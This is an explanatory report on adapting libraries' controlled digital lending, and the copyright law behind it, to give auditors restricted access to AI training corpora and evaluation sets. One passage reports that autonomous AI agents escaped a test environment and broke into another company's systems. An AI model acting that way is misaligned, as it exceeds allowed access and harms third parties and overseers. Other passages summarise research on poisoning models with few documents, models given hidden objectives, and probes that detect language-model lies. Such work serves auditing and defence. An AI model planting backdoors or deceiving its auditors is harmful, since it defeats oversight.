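# Controlled Digital Lending as a Model for Access to Restricted AI Training and Evaluation Data

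## How controlled digital lending works and what AI auditors and developers would borrow

In controlled digital lending (CDL), a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan in place of the print copy for a limited time. The library never lends more copies at once, print and digital combined, than it has lawfully acquired. American librarians and copyright lawyers developed the practice in the 2010s, mainly for twentieth-century books, many of which are still in copyright but not sold in electronic form.

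Some of the data behind AI systems is also hard to access. A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text or other material, much of which the developer has no right to republish. Testers then measure the model with an evaluation set, a collection of questions or tasks that should not have appeared in its training data. External auditors, who check claims about a model or its data, often cannot see either collection. Academic researchers and small developers lack lawful access to digitized books on the scale available to the largest companies. Lending might help all of these groups. A custodian would keep the data and decide who may use it and how, without publishing any of it. Readers need to understand the library procedure before they can judge how far this analogy holds.

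### One loan, from purchase to return

A library might own one copy of an out-of-print history from 1962, which it bought new, so the publisher has been paid. Staff scan the pages and store the file where readers cannot access it. When a reader asks for the digital version, the library takes the print copy out of circulation, for instance by moving it to locked stacks, and its lending software releases an encrypted file that opens only for that reader. Such software is a form of digital rights management (DRM), meaning technical controls that stop users from copying or sharing a file. Anyone else who wants the book joins a queue. On the due date the file stops opening, and the library can lend the scan to the next person or put the print copy back on the shelf.

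Bailey, Courtney and colleagues, in *Position Statement on Controlled Digital Lending by Libraries*, set six conditions for a proper program. The library must:

1. acquire the original lawfully;
2. own it, not merely license it;
3. keep the number of copies in circulation, in all formats, within the number of physical copies it owns;
4. lend each digital copy to one user at a time;
5. set loan periods comparable to those for print;
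6. use DRM to prevent copying and redistribution.

The third condition is the owned-to-loaned ratio. For any one title it comes to

D ≤ N − P

where N is the number of copies the library owns, P the number of print copies in use and D the number of digital loans. A library with three copies may lend three scans and no print, two scans and one print copy, or one scan and two print copies. If all three print copies are out, it can lend no scan at all.

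P includes print copies on open shelves as well as those checked out, because Hansen and Courtney, in *A White Paper on Controlled Digital Lending of Library Books*, want the print copy behind a digital loan to be unavailable even for consultation. A library that owns three copies of a book and lends two scans therefore locks away two print copies and leaves one for visitors.

Bailey and colleagues also list arrangements their argument does not cover. A library may not post an in-copyright scan without DRM, serve several readers at once from a single purchased copy, or scan a book it has borrowed from another library. A company may not buy books, scan them and lend the scans for a fee or alongside advertising, even to one customer at a time. This last exclusion complicates applying the model to AI, because the corpus is usually held by a company.

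Opponents dispute that any of this is lending. The National Writers Union, an American group, argues that CDL involves making one unauthorized copy when a book is scanned and another for every borrower, and that page images can remain in a browser's cache after the loan ends.

### The copyright rules behind the ratio

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives copyright owners several exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce a work and to distribute copies of it. Most of the legal difficulty for digital lending comes from the reproduction right. Lending a printed book makes no new copy, but a library that lends digitally makes one copy when it scans the book and another when it sends the file to a reader's device. Similarly, an AI developer reproduces every work in a training corpus when it assembles the corpus, and would do so again by sending the corpus to an auditor.

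First sale is the rule that lets libraries lend printed books. Under section 109, the owner of a lawfully made copy may sell, lend or give away that particular copy without the rightsholder's permission. Lawyers also call this rule exhaustion, because the first authorized sale ends the rightsholder's control over where the copy goes next. But section 109 limits only the distribution right and does not excuse making a new copy. ReDigi ran a marketplace for second-hand music files, and its software deleted the seller's file during the transfer. A federal court still found that ReDigi had infringed the reproduction right, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2018.

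Supporters of CDL therefore rely on fair use, the defense in section 107 that permits some unlicensed copying. A court weighs four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the user takes; and the effect on the work's market or value. On the first factor, Bailey and colleagues stress that libraries lend without profit and for research and learning. On the second, they expect scholarly, factual and out-of-print books to fare best. The third looks unfavorable because the borrower gets the whole book, but they answer that the loan is temporary and that libraries have always lent whole books. On the fourth, supporters use the ratio to argue that if a library never lends more copies than it bought, publishers lose no more sales than they already lose to ordinary library lending.

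Hansen and Courtney concede that CDL is not clearly transformative. Courts favor transformative uses, meaning those whose purpose differs from that of the original work, but a CDL borrower reads the book, which is what the author wrote it for. Hansen and Courtney also discuss a case in which the court rejected a fair use defense even though the defendant had kept something close to the ratio. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department bought 3,663 licenses for a program, installed it on 6,007 computers and kept the number of user accounts below the number of licenses. They distinguish the case from CDL because the court treated the use as commercial and because the vendor was actively selling licenses. Both features would often be present when a company borrows data to train a model.

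### From Wu's proposal to Open Library

The Boston Library Consortium's *Background* page on CDL credits the principles to a 2011 article by Michelle Wu, the director of Georgetown University's law library. In her plan, Taking Academic Law Libraries Online (TALLO), Wu proposed that law libraries build a shared digital collection and circulate exactly as many copies of each volume as they had bought. Fortney and Ewing's history for University of California library users dates the first large lending program to the same year, when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, opened one with 150 partner libraries on its Open Library website. The collection held about 80,000 e-books, and anyone with a free account could borrow five at a time for up to two weeks. Hansen and Courtney imply that the program started around 2010.

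The name came later. Fortney and Ewing date the position statement to 2017, but infoDOCKET's *Copyright Experts Publish Two Documents on the Controlled Digital Lending* (2018) reported the statement and the white paper together on September 28, 2018, so 2018 is the safer date. Wu, Hansen and Courtney were three of the statement's six authors. They insisted on control, a concern that dates back to at least 2001, when the US Copyright Office advised against extending first sale to digital files, mostly because the technology of the time could not guarantee that a sender would delete a file after forwarding it. Under CDL, an institution keeps count of the copies, so compliance does not depend on the user's good faith.

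The Internet Archive temporarily gave up that control on March 24, 2020. With libraries closed by the pandemic, it suspended its waiting lists and let any number of people borrow the same scan. Four publishers sued that June over the whole lending program, not just the emergency version. They won in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024.

### HathiTrust's narrower kind of lending

HathiTrust, a digital library that American research universities founded in 2008, generally does not lend scans of in-copyright books, though descriptions of CDL sometimes present it as doing so. It holds more than 18 million volumes, and *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) puts the in-copyright share at roughly 58%. Users can search these volumes, and approved researchers can run computations on them inside a locked virtual computer called a data capsule. Ordinarily,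 only people with print disabilities have had full reading access to in-copyright books. An archived page of HathiTrust's access rules lists one other small exception, which allowed one-to-one viewing of some out-of-print books whose paper copies had become brittle.

Lending on a large scale began on March 31, 2020, when HathiTrust (2020) launched its Emergency Temporary Access Service (ETAS) for member libraries that had lost normal use of their print collections. Students, faculty and staff logged in through their university and could open scans of books their library held in print. A library with three copies of a book could have three simultaneous readers. Under the terms of service, HathiTrust's *ETAS* (2021), readers could not download books, and libraries were to avoid lending the print version of any title the service covered. This is stricter than the CDL formula because it holds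 P at zero. According to Fortney and Ewing, each checkout lasted an hour and readers could easily renew it.

HathiTrust applied the limit institution by institution, so ten universities with one copy each could support ten readers of the same scan. The University of California pooled its campuses' holdings and based its limit on the combined total. By May 22, 2020, 171 campuses in the United States and Canada were using ETAS. On an average day, about 2,200 people opened some 3,800 items, and each person read roughly 50 pages.

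ETAS also served libraries that closed for reasons other than the pandemic. The University of California switched it off between July and September 2021 as its libraries reopened, but HathiTrust continued to offer it to members facing an unexpected closure of more than 48 hours, according to its *Emergency Temporary Access Service* page. Tulane University activated it after Hurricane Ida and kept it until December 31, 2021. According to Howard-Tilton Memorial Library's *HathiTrust Emergency Online Access to Howard-Tilton Books Will End Before Spring 2022*, the service made 46% of the library's print collection readable online, compared with about 26% normally. HathiTrust does not describe ETAS as CDL, though the University of California sees the same "own one; loan one" principle in it.

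ETAS is evidence that one-to-one lending can run across many institutions at once, with verified users and automatic time limits. But its users read pages in a browser, which is far too slow for training an AI model.

### Why AI data stays restricted

AI developers use books very differently from readers. In an example from Tarkowski and colleagues, a developer cuts a 900-page book of 400,000 words into about 50 chunks, shuffles them and breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers also want many books at once. Books3, a dataset that several developers used, held the text of more than 170,000 books and apparently came from a website with no authority to distribute all of them. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI included Books3 in The Pile, an open training dataset that it released in 2020. Publication let anyone examine the contents, but it also led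 rightsholders to send notices demanding that websites take the dataset down.

Copyright is thus one reason to keep a corpus closed, and it affects a great deal of material. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) finds extensive copyrighted content in The Pile and two other well-known training sets, C4 and Dolma. Contracts can impose separate restrictions. Publishers' e-book terms often forbid text mining or AI use, and Tarkowski and colleagues note that lawyers in the United States generally take such terms to override fair use. Google attached contractual limits to the scans it made for HathiTrust's member libraries, and anyone building a training set from them would have to deal with those limits first.

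Other restrictions have nothing to do with authors' rights. Text from the web contains personal information, and even a lawfully published book can raise privacy problems. HathiTrust kept some volumes closed to everyone during ETAS for privacy reasons. Trade secrecy protects a developer's choice and mixture of sources. Tarkowski and colleagues put Google's collection at 40 million scanned books and think the company is unlikely to share the scans while they give it a competitive advantage. Some material is illegal to hold. Image collections gathered from the web have been found to contain pictures of child sexual abuse, which a custodian cannot simply lend to an auditor.

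Evaluation sets need secrecy to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a training corpus. A model can then score well by recalling them, and the score no longer measures ability. Developers collect text from the open web, so a published test may end up in their training data. The owner of a test therefore has reason to withhold it even from the company whose model it is meant to measure. That company may also be withholding its corpus, and an auditor needs to compare the test with the corpus to check for contamination.

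The owned-to-loaned ratio was designed for copyright and does little to protect privacy or keep tests secret, since a single borrower can expose a medical record or leak a test. Even for copyright, the ratio fits only part of a typical corpus because it assumes a purchased copy. CDL excludes licensed works, and there is no obvious number of owned copies for a web page that a developer's software collected for free. The other controls apply more broadly, because a custodian can check a borrower's identity, limit the session and block downloads whatever the reason for the restriction.

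### Three kinds of borrower

An auditor inspecting a corpus is the closest equivalent to a library reader. The auditor might want to know whether the corpus contains a particular book, whether the developer removed personal data as it claimed, or whether a test has leaked into the training text. The auditor needs to keep only the findings, not a copy of the corpus. Unlike a library reader, the auditor would mostly use software to run searches and counts, since no one can read through a modern corpus.

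An evaluator borrows an evaluation set to run it against a model. Library DRM guards against copying by the borrower, but here the greater risk may be the model's developer. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can record the questions sent to it, even if the evaluator honors the lending agreement.

A developer training a model asks for the most access, because training requires the full text in bulk and in a form that software can process. HathiTrust's research tools do not allow the kinds of manipulation involved, according to Tarkowski and colleagues. A developer who returns the data also gives up less than a reader who returns a book. The developer can delete every file on the due date and still keep the trained model, which may have memorized some passages closely enough to reproduce them. Libraries accept that readers remember what they read, but a developer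 could serve memorized passages to millions of customers, which a reader cannot do from memory.

### Existing proposals

No one appears to have proposed CDL by name as a way to provide access to AI data. This is weak evidence of a gap, because a similar scheme could easily go by another name, and several plans come close. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) calls for a centralized, trusted source of book data, in which the libraries that contributed to Google's scanning project would open their scans to academic researchers training language models. Tarkowski and colleagues consider a "books data commons," a shared collection of digitized books that might admit only authorized users and attach duties to their access. Open Future's *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons* examines a single point of access to public-domain books for researchers and AI developers.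 Libraries can share these books without any lending rule.

The closest parallel is the Public Interest Corpus, a plan for research libraries to supply books for academic and nonprofit AI training and computational research. Cohen's *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (2026) describes a secure technical environment with authenticated users and safeguards against infringement. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) recommends running the corpus through an existing research service and names HathiTrust as a natural candidate. When the planning phase ended in April 2026, the project's leaders were still raising money to build it.

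One of those leaders, Dave Hansen, co-wrote the CDL white paper, so he would be a likely person to apply the owned-to-loaned ratio to AI. But the legal case that Authors Alliance made when it announced the plan relies on court decisions that treat computation on texts as a transformative fair use. Under that theory, the researcher's software does not replace a reader's copy of the book, so a library would not need to count the copies it owns.

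## Deciding whether an auditor needs the data itself

Lending a training corpus would cost more and raise harder legal problems than answering questions about it, so an auditor should work out the least access it needs. There are roughly five levels of access, and examples of each exist, mostly involving corpora that anyone could download.

| Level of access | What the auditor receives | A question it can answer |
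|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The developer's own description of the data | Which sources does the developer say it used? |
| Membership query | A yes or no for a given passage | Does the corpus contain this book or test question? |
| Text search | Counts and short extracts | How often does a passage occur, and in what context? |
| Random sample | Whole documents picked by chance | Roughly what share of the corpus contains personal data? |
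| Computation over the whole corpus | The output of the auditor's own program | How many documents did the developer's privacy filter miss, and where are they? |

Even with none of these, an auditor can look for traces of the corpus in the model, because language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data than to new text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) bases a test on this tendency. The test splits a document into passages, scores each passage from the probabilities the model gives its tokens, and combines the scores so that a few revealing passages still count in a long book. It compares the result with scores for similar documents that the model was definitely not trained on. The method can list suspect documents while keeping the expected share of false accusations below a chosen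 limit.

But the method needs a model interface that reports token probabilities, documents known to be absent from the corpus, and others whose presence or absence the auditor already knows, perhaps from the developer. In one trial on 165 books, Niu and colleagues had to treat publication in or before 2021 as a sign that a book was in the training data. The method gives statistical evidence of whether a document is in the corpus, while searching the corpus could settle the question.

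### What each level can answer

A published summary is the easiest thing for a developer to provide, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it. It lists the sources, languages and topics the developer claims to have included or left out. An auditor cannot verify these claims from the summary alone, so they would mainly use it to decide what to ask for next.

Membership queries, which test whether a passage is in a corpus, require sharing little data. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) split a corpus into consecutive 50-character strips and use hash functions to convert each strip into a set of positions in a long row of bits. They switch on the bits at those positions and discard the text. To test a passage, a user hashes every 50-character stretch of it and checks whether the corresponding bits are on. This structure, a Bloom filter, never misses a strip that was added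 to it, but it sometimes reports a match by coincidence. For The Pile, the false match rate was about 1 in 1,000, and the filter took up 27 GB, roughly 3% of the size of the data. Any verbatim copy of at least 99 characters contains at least one whole strip, so the filter will always detect it.

Marone and Van Durme point out that a company could release such a filter without revealing its exact training data. The auditor could keep the filter and run it privately without needing a loan of the data, which helps if the passages to check come from a secret evaluation set. *StarCoder* (2023), which presents a model that writes computer code, describes a 26 GB filter published alongside a full search index. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used a 90 GB filter to check whether a 68 TB code dataset contained particular bugs and their fixes. However, a filter shows no context and misses reworded text.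 An auditor also has to trust that the developer built it from the entire corpus, a problem that affects every level of access.

Text search shows an auditor the context that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. The language model BLOOM was trained on the ROOTS corpus, 1.6 TB of text in 46 human and 13 programming languages. Only approved researchers could obtain the whole corpus, but *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that let anyone search it and see extracts of up to 128 words, with personal information masked. The team found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, all to Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. A simple yes would have misled someone checking whether BLOOM could have learned of Elizabeth II's death in 2022. Searches also showed that XNLI, a multilingual test of language understanding, had leaked into the corpus, so XNLI was no longer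 a fair test of BLOOM.

As in the lending model, the custodian in this arrangement keeps the text and controls what users see. The arrangement also works on much larger collections. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 TB of web text in 50 days on a single computing node and could count most phrases within seconds. They used the index to look for contamination, classing a test question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the corpus. When they checked DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB training dataset, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a popular knowledge test, were dirty, as were 40.1% of those from SQuAD, a reading test. The search requires exact matches, including capitalization, so it could miss questions with small changes.

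Search can also reveal more than a custodian intends. Marone and Van Durme warn that a user could extract whole documents by repeatedly extending a query. Piktus and colleagues argue that short extracts make it impractical to rebuild the full corpus. That is probably right for a 1.6 TB corpus, but it is less reassuring to a writer whose one book is in it. A custodian would need to limit both the number of queries and the length of the extracts.

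All of this assumes that the auditor knows what to search for. A random sample is better for discovering what a corpus contains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 12.8 million images from CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Even the sample was too large to inspect by eye, so the researchers used software to read text inside the images and flag likely personal details, then scaled up the results. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés. The dataset's creators had tried to blur people's faces, but the researchers estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces. An auditor might want to check this kind of claim about cleaning a dataset, and a summary would not have exposed the failure.

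### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that a fraction p of the documents in a corpus has some fault, such as an unmasked medical record, and that an auditor draws n documents at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty document, the auditor needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, this gives n ≈ 3/p. If 1 document in 100,000 is faulty, the auditor must sample about 300,000. At a minute each, reading them would take one person 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work. The résumés in CommonPool are about this rare, at an estimated 1 image in 94,000.

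The size of a corpus barely affects the chance that a random sample will reveal a fault, unless the sample is a large part of the corpus. But a rare fault can do more harm in a larger corpus. ROOTS has about 598 million documents. A fault in 1 of every 100,000 would affect nearly 6,000 of them, yet an auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of those affected.

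The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. If n documents contain no faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 clean documents, that limit is about 1 in 333, so a corpus the size of ROOTS could still contain almost 1.8 million faulty documents. Both calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every fault. An auditor who spots only half of them needs twice the sample. Neither calculation applies if the developer picks the documents instead of drawing them at random.

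Very rare faults can be serious. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden malfunction in models of every size they tested. An auditor would have to sample about 7 million documents from a corpus as large as ROOTS to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 such documents.

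Finding faults this rare requires a program that examines every document. The program could also search for reworded test questions, or repeat the developer's own filtering to see whether it worked as claimed. But the auditor would still have to read some documents. A detector might catch every faulty document but wrongly flag 1 clean document in 1,000. If 1 document in 100,000 were faulty, a scan of 598 million documents would then produce about 6,000 real alerts and 598,000 false ones. The auditor would have to open a sample of the flagged documents to find out that only about 1% of the alerts were genuine. When Hong and colleagues checked the personal details that their software had flagged, many were not personal details. If a custodian allowed computation but never let the auditor see a document, the results would be very hard to interpret.

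### Experiments on auditor access

There is little direct evidence on how much seeing the data improves an audit. The best-known experiment is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams investigated a language model that had been given a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the training data and the model's weights (the numerical values that training adjusts) uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API (an interface for sending queries and receiving replies) did not.

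The game suggests that weights and training data together can reveal something that queries alone do not. It cannot show how much the data contributed, because no team had one without the other. Separating their effects would take at least two more groups, one with the weights but not the data and one with the data but not the weights. Each group would need several teams, since some teams may be better at auditing than others.

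Goyal and colleagues ran a more systematic study of what auditors need, varying three resources they call access, data and compute. The title could mislead readers interested in corpora, because "data" here means the number of queries to the model, or of recorded exchanges with it, not the material the model was trained on. "Access" means how much of the model's internal workings the auditor can see, and "compute" means the size of the small neural network, or probe, that performs the audit. They tested different combinations of these resources on three tasks.

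- **Measuring unfairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Detecting manipulation.** The probe had to tell whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes that saw only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to internal values helped most.
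- **Detecting lies by language models.** On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained to spot. The first two tasks also used small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models.

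The study does support matching access to the question, since the most useful resource changed from one task to the next. Goyal and colleagues leave access to training data for future work, but their method would suit studying it. Researchers could plant known faults in a corpus, give auditors different levels of access and count how many faults each group found. Until someone does this, the case for letting auditors into a corpus depends mostly on reasoning about particular questions, such as the sampling problem above.

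### Proposals for access and developers' objections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) recommends giving auditors of the most advanced AI companies "deep, secure access" to non-public information, in proportion to the risks and to how much confidence the audit is supposed to provide. It also recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. The paper is less clear about whether auditors should have access to the training data itself. Its list of possible kinds of access mentions only summaries of training data, but its glossary includes the data in "white-box" access, the fullest kind.

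Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, are more specific. They divide disclosure about training data into three grades:

1. Minimal disclosure covers the topics and sources that the developer excluded, and any included topics with both harmless and dangerous uses.
2. Substantial disclosure adds the proportion of such dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the developer's filters.
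3. Comprehensive disclosure adds a quantitative breakdown of the corpus, details of how the developer selected and filtered it, and "controlled querying of datasets".

Controlled querying could range from membership checks to running programs over the whole corpus. It is also a long way from current practice. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no leading company had gone beyond the minimal grade.

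One reason companies are reluctant to share data with auditors is trade secrecy, since an auditor who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes companies' growing reluctance to share data to competition between them. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls can restrict who sees certain material. These accounts of developers' concerns come from researchers, most of whom favor wider access, so companies might put the case more strongly.

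The other main objection is workload. Someone at the company has to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise the visitors, often just before a product launch. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Money is also a constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more.

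Both groups think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored laptops, work on company premises and "clean rooms", the isolated environments in which companies planning a merger examine each other's confidential records. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically and give auditors only the information they need, much like a library loan with a due date. But an expired account would not stop auditors from remembering what they saw, so both proposals also rely on confidentiality agreements.

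In practice, companies can set much narrower terms. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An independent custodian might give auditors more freedom and leave the developer with less supervising to do. But the custodian would probably need its own copy of the corpus, and a company that worries about showing its data to an auditor for a week may be even less willing to let a custodian store it.

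## Checking whether a library may lend its scans

Supporters of CDL expected fair use to excuse the copying as long as a library kept to the owned-to-loaned ratio. The main ruling on the question, *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), went against them. It came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In two earlier cases, the court had allowed libraries and Google to scan millions of whole books so that people could search them.

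No court appears to have decided whether fair use covers lending a corpus to an AI auditor, so anyone planning such a loan has to reason from these cases. They suggest that the number of copies on loan matters much less than what the borrower does with the text and how much of it the borrower can read.

### The Internet Archive's program and the lawsuit

The Internet Archive acquired used books through an affiliated nonprofit, scanned them and left the paper copies in shipping containers. When the case reached the courts, the website held more than 3.2 million in-copyright books, and users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

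Until 2018 the Archive lent only as many scans of a title as it had paper copies in storage. It then began to count other libraries' copies too. A partner library sent in its catalog, and for every title that matched a scan, the Archive allowed one more simultaneous loan. The trial court's opinion, *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (Koeltl, 2023), gives the example of *Little House on the Prairie*. If the Archive stored one copy and three partner libraries each had one, four people could borrow the scan at once. By late 2021, 62 libraries had joined.

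During the 2020 emergency program, up to 10,000 people could borrow the same scan. Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued on June 1, and the Archive restored the owned-to-loaned ratio on June 16. The suit concerned 127 books, including *The Catcher in the Rye*, *The Bell Jar* and *Wind Power for Dummies*, all of which were on sale as e-books and available for libraries to license.

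Libraries usually license e-books for a limited period or number of loans instead of buying them. A HarperCollins license, for instance, can expire after 26 loans. The standard license lets one person at a time read each copy the library has paid for. Penguin earned around $59 million a year from library e-books.

The Archive did not deny copying and distributing the books without permission but argued that this was fair use. Koeltl ruled for the publishers on March 24, 2023, without a trial, and the appeals court affirmed the judgment on September 4, 2024. The Archive asked neither the full appeals court nor the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*, a case summary by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. That left in place an injunction against copying or distributing those of the publishers' books that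 are also available for electronic licensing.

### How the appeals court applied the four factors

All four factors favored the publishers. The court held that the purpose of the lending was not transformative, since people borrowed the scans to read them. An e-book made from a print book is a derivative work, a new version, like a translation or a film, that copyright law reserves to the owner. The Archive replied that scanning made lending more efficient and let writers link directly to a book. The court thought the publishers' own e-books already offered most of that efficiency. It answered the point about links by citing its 2018 ruling against TVEyes, a paid service whose clients could search recorded television and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Under that ruling, a use does not become transformative just because it helps someone do research.

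The Archive won on one point, whether its lending was commercial. Koeltl had ruled that it was, because the Archive asked for donations and earned money when readers followed a link to a used bookseller. The appeals court considered both too remote from the lending and held that the use was noncommercial. That should reassure a nonprofit custodian, but it did not change the result, because the court gives more weight to whether a use is transformative.

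The second factor, the nature of the works, rarely decides a case. The court noted that even *Wind Power for Dummies* contains its author's own way of explaining the facts. Bailey and colleagues had expected factual books to have the strongest case under CDL, but the court's reasoning gives that expectation little support. The third factor is the amount used, and the Archive had copied whole books and shown them to the public in full. Copying a whole work can be fair if a transformative purpose requires it, but the court had found no such purpose.

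The only real dispute over evidence concerned the fourth factor, harm to the market. Rasmus Jørgensen, an expert witness for the Archive, examined what happened when the Archive ended its emergency program and restored its limit. If free scans had been drawing readers away from licensed e-books, library loans of those e-books should then have risen. They fell instead, and so did Hachette's print and e-book sales, by 21% and 29%. But the surge in e-book reading early in the pandemic was fading at the same time, and Jørgensen had not separated the two effects. Another expert, Imke Reimers, found no statistically significant harm to the books' Amazon sales rankings, but her study covered only print editions, and rankings are not a reliable measure of revenue.

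The publishers offered no sales analysis of their own, and the court did not require one. A defendant who claims fair use has to show that the use does no market harm, and the court thought it "self-evident" that widespread free lending would hurt sales. The Archive lost on this factor partly because it had the burden of proof, so the case did not establish how many sales, if any, a publisher loses to one-to-one lending.

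### Why the ratio did not help

The ratio limits how many copies are in use at once, but the reproduction right concerns whether anyone made a new copy. The Second Circuit had already addressed this difference in *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a case about reselling digital music files. ReDigi could not rely on first sale because it had made a new copy on its server, even though the seller's file was deleted. The court left any broader rule to Congress.

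ReDigi's fair use defense failed too, because its customers received complete, unchanged recordings that competed with new sales. Koeltl saw the same problem in the Archive's lending, and the appeals court quoted *ReDigi* when it rejected the ratio.

The ratio also relies on the assumption that buying a print book pays for its use in any format. Koeltl found that publishers do not set print prices on that basis and are entitled to revenue from each format. The publishers' standard e-book license already allows one reader per copy, so a library that followed the ratio perfectly would offer much the same service for free. The Archive itself promoted this to libraries as a way to avoid a second purchase, in a presentation subtitled "Or, You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

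In practice, the Archive could not even show that it was keeping to the ratio. It could not check whether partner libraries had withdrawn their print copies, and it knew that some had left them on the shelves. A partner might move a book to a reference room, but visitors could still read it there while someone else borrowed the scan. The Archive and its partners did not tell each other when they lent a scan or a print copy, and the Archive never took action against a library that broke the rule. In the formula D ≤ N − P, the Archive was counting its partners' copies in N without knowing P.

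Better records would not have changed the outcome. Koeltl wrote that even fully enforcing the ratio would not excuse the copying. On appeal, the Archive asked to keep lending scans of the books it owned itself, whose paper copies were in storage. The court refused, saying its analysis would not be substantially different for those books.

### The publishers' case and the libraries' reply

The Authors Guild, which represents writers, said after the 2023 judgment that no precedent allowed anyone to scan thousands of books and make them available in full. The publishers argued more broadly that authors earn royalties on each format, and that free copies reduce the income that makes writing worthwhile. The novelist Sandra Cisneros told the court that she was counting on her royalties to support her in old age. She said that finding her books on the Archive's website was like seeing her stolen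 possessions on sale in a pawn shop.

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that sided with the Archive, argued that libraries have always bought books and lent them out, and that the Archive did the same with scans, still with one reader per copy. The appeals court also acknowledged libraries' complaint that they can lend a print book until it falls apart, while an e-book license often costs more and has to be renewed. The court answered that Congress had already balanced these interests in the Copyright Act.

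HathiTrust (2023) filed a brief that supported neither side and made a narrower objection, that Koeltl had treated the Archive's program as CDL itself even though librarians disagree about which practices the term covers. HathiTrust's own emergency service was open only to users of the library that owned the print copy, whereas the Archive relied on partner libraries' copies to justify lending to people who did not belong to those libraries. HathiTrust asked the court to judge other programs on their own facts.

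That argument is weaker since the appeal, because the court said it would have ruled the same way on the Archive's own books, so pooling copies did not decide the case. A service like HathiTrust's can still point to its verified users and its limited, temporary purpose, which no court has considered. For ordinary lending, Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* calls the future of large-scale CDL under fair use "bleak", which seems right for books that are also sold as e-books.

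### Copying that the same court allowed

Authors had sued HathiTrust itself over its digital library, which held more than ten million works at the time of the Second Circuit's decision in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014). The public could search the in-copyright books but could see only the page numbers where a term appeared and how often it appeared on each page. The court called this a "quintessentially transformative use". HathiTrust had to copy whole books to make them searchable, and the court accepted that it also needed four copies of the collection, two on servers and two on backup tapes.

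The plaintiffs argued that they might one day have sold licenses for searching their books. The court replied that lost license fees count only when the new use substitutes for the original, and a list of page numbers does not substitute for a book. After hearing about HathiTrust's precautions, it also rejected the claim that hackers might release the collection. For example, only nine people had keys to the server racks, and software blocked anyone who opened pages as fast as a machine would.

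The same decision let HathiTrust give whole books to people with print disabilities. The court did not consider this transformative, since those users would read the books like anyone else. It still found the use fair, because Congress had endorsed copying for blind readers and publishers hardly served that market. The court has therefore accepted, in unusual circumstances, that lending whole texts for reading can be fair.

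Another part of the case nearly tested the ratio ten years before *Hachette*. The University of Michigan had planned to let library users read "orphan works", meaning out-of-print books whose copyright owners it could not find. It would have capped simultaneous readers at the number of print copies the library owned. The university suspended the project before launch because it feared its screening was not reliably excluding books still in print. The court declined to rule on the plan because it might never go ahead or affect the authors who were suing.

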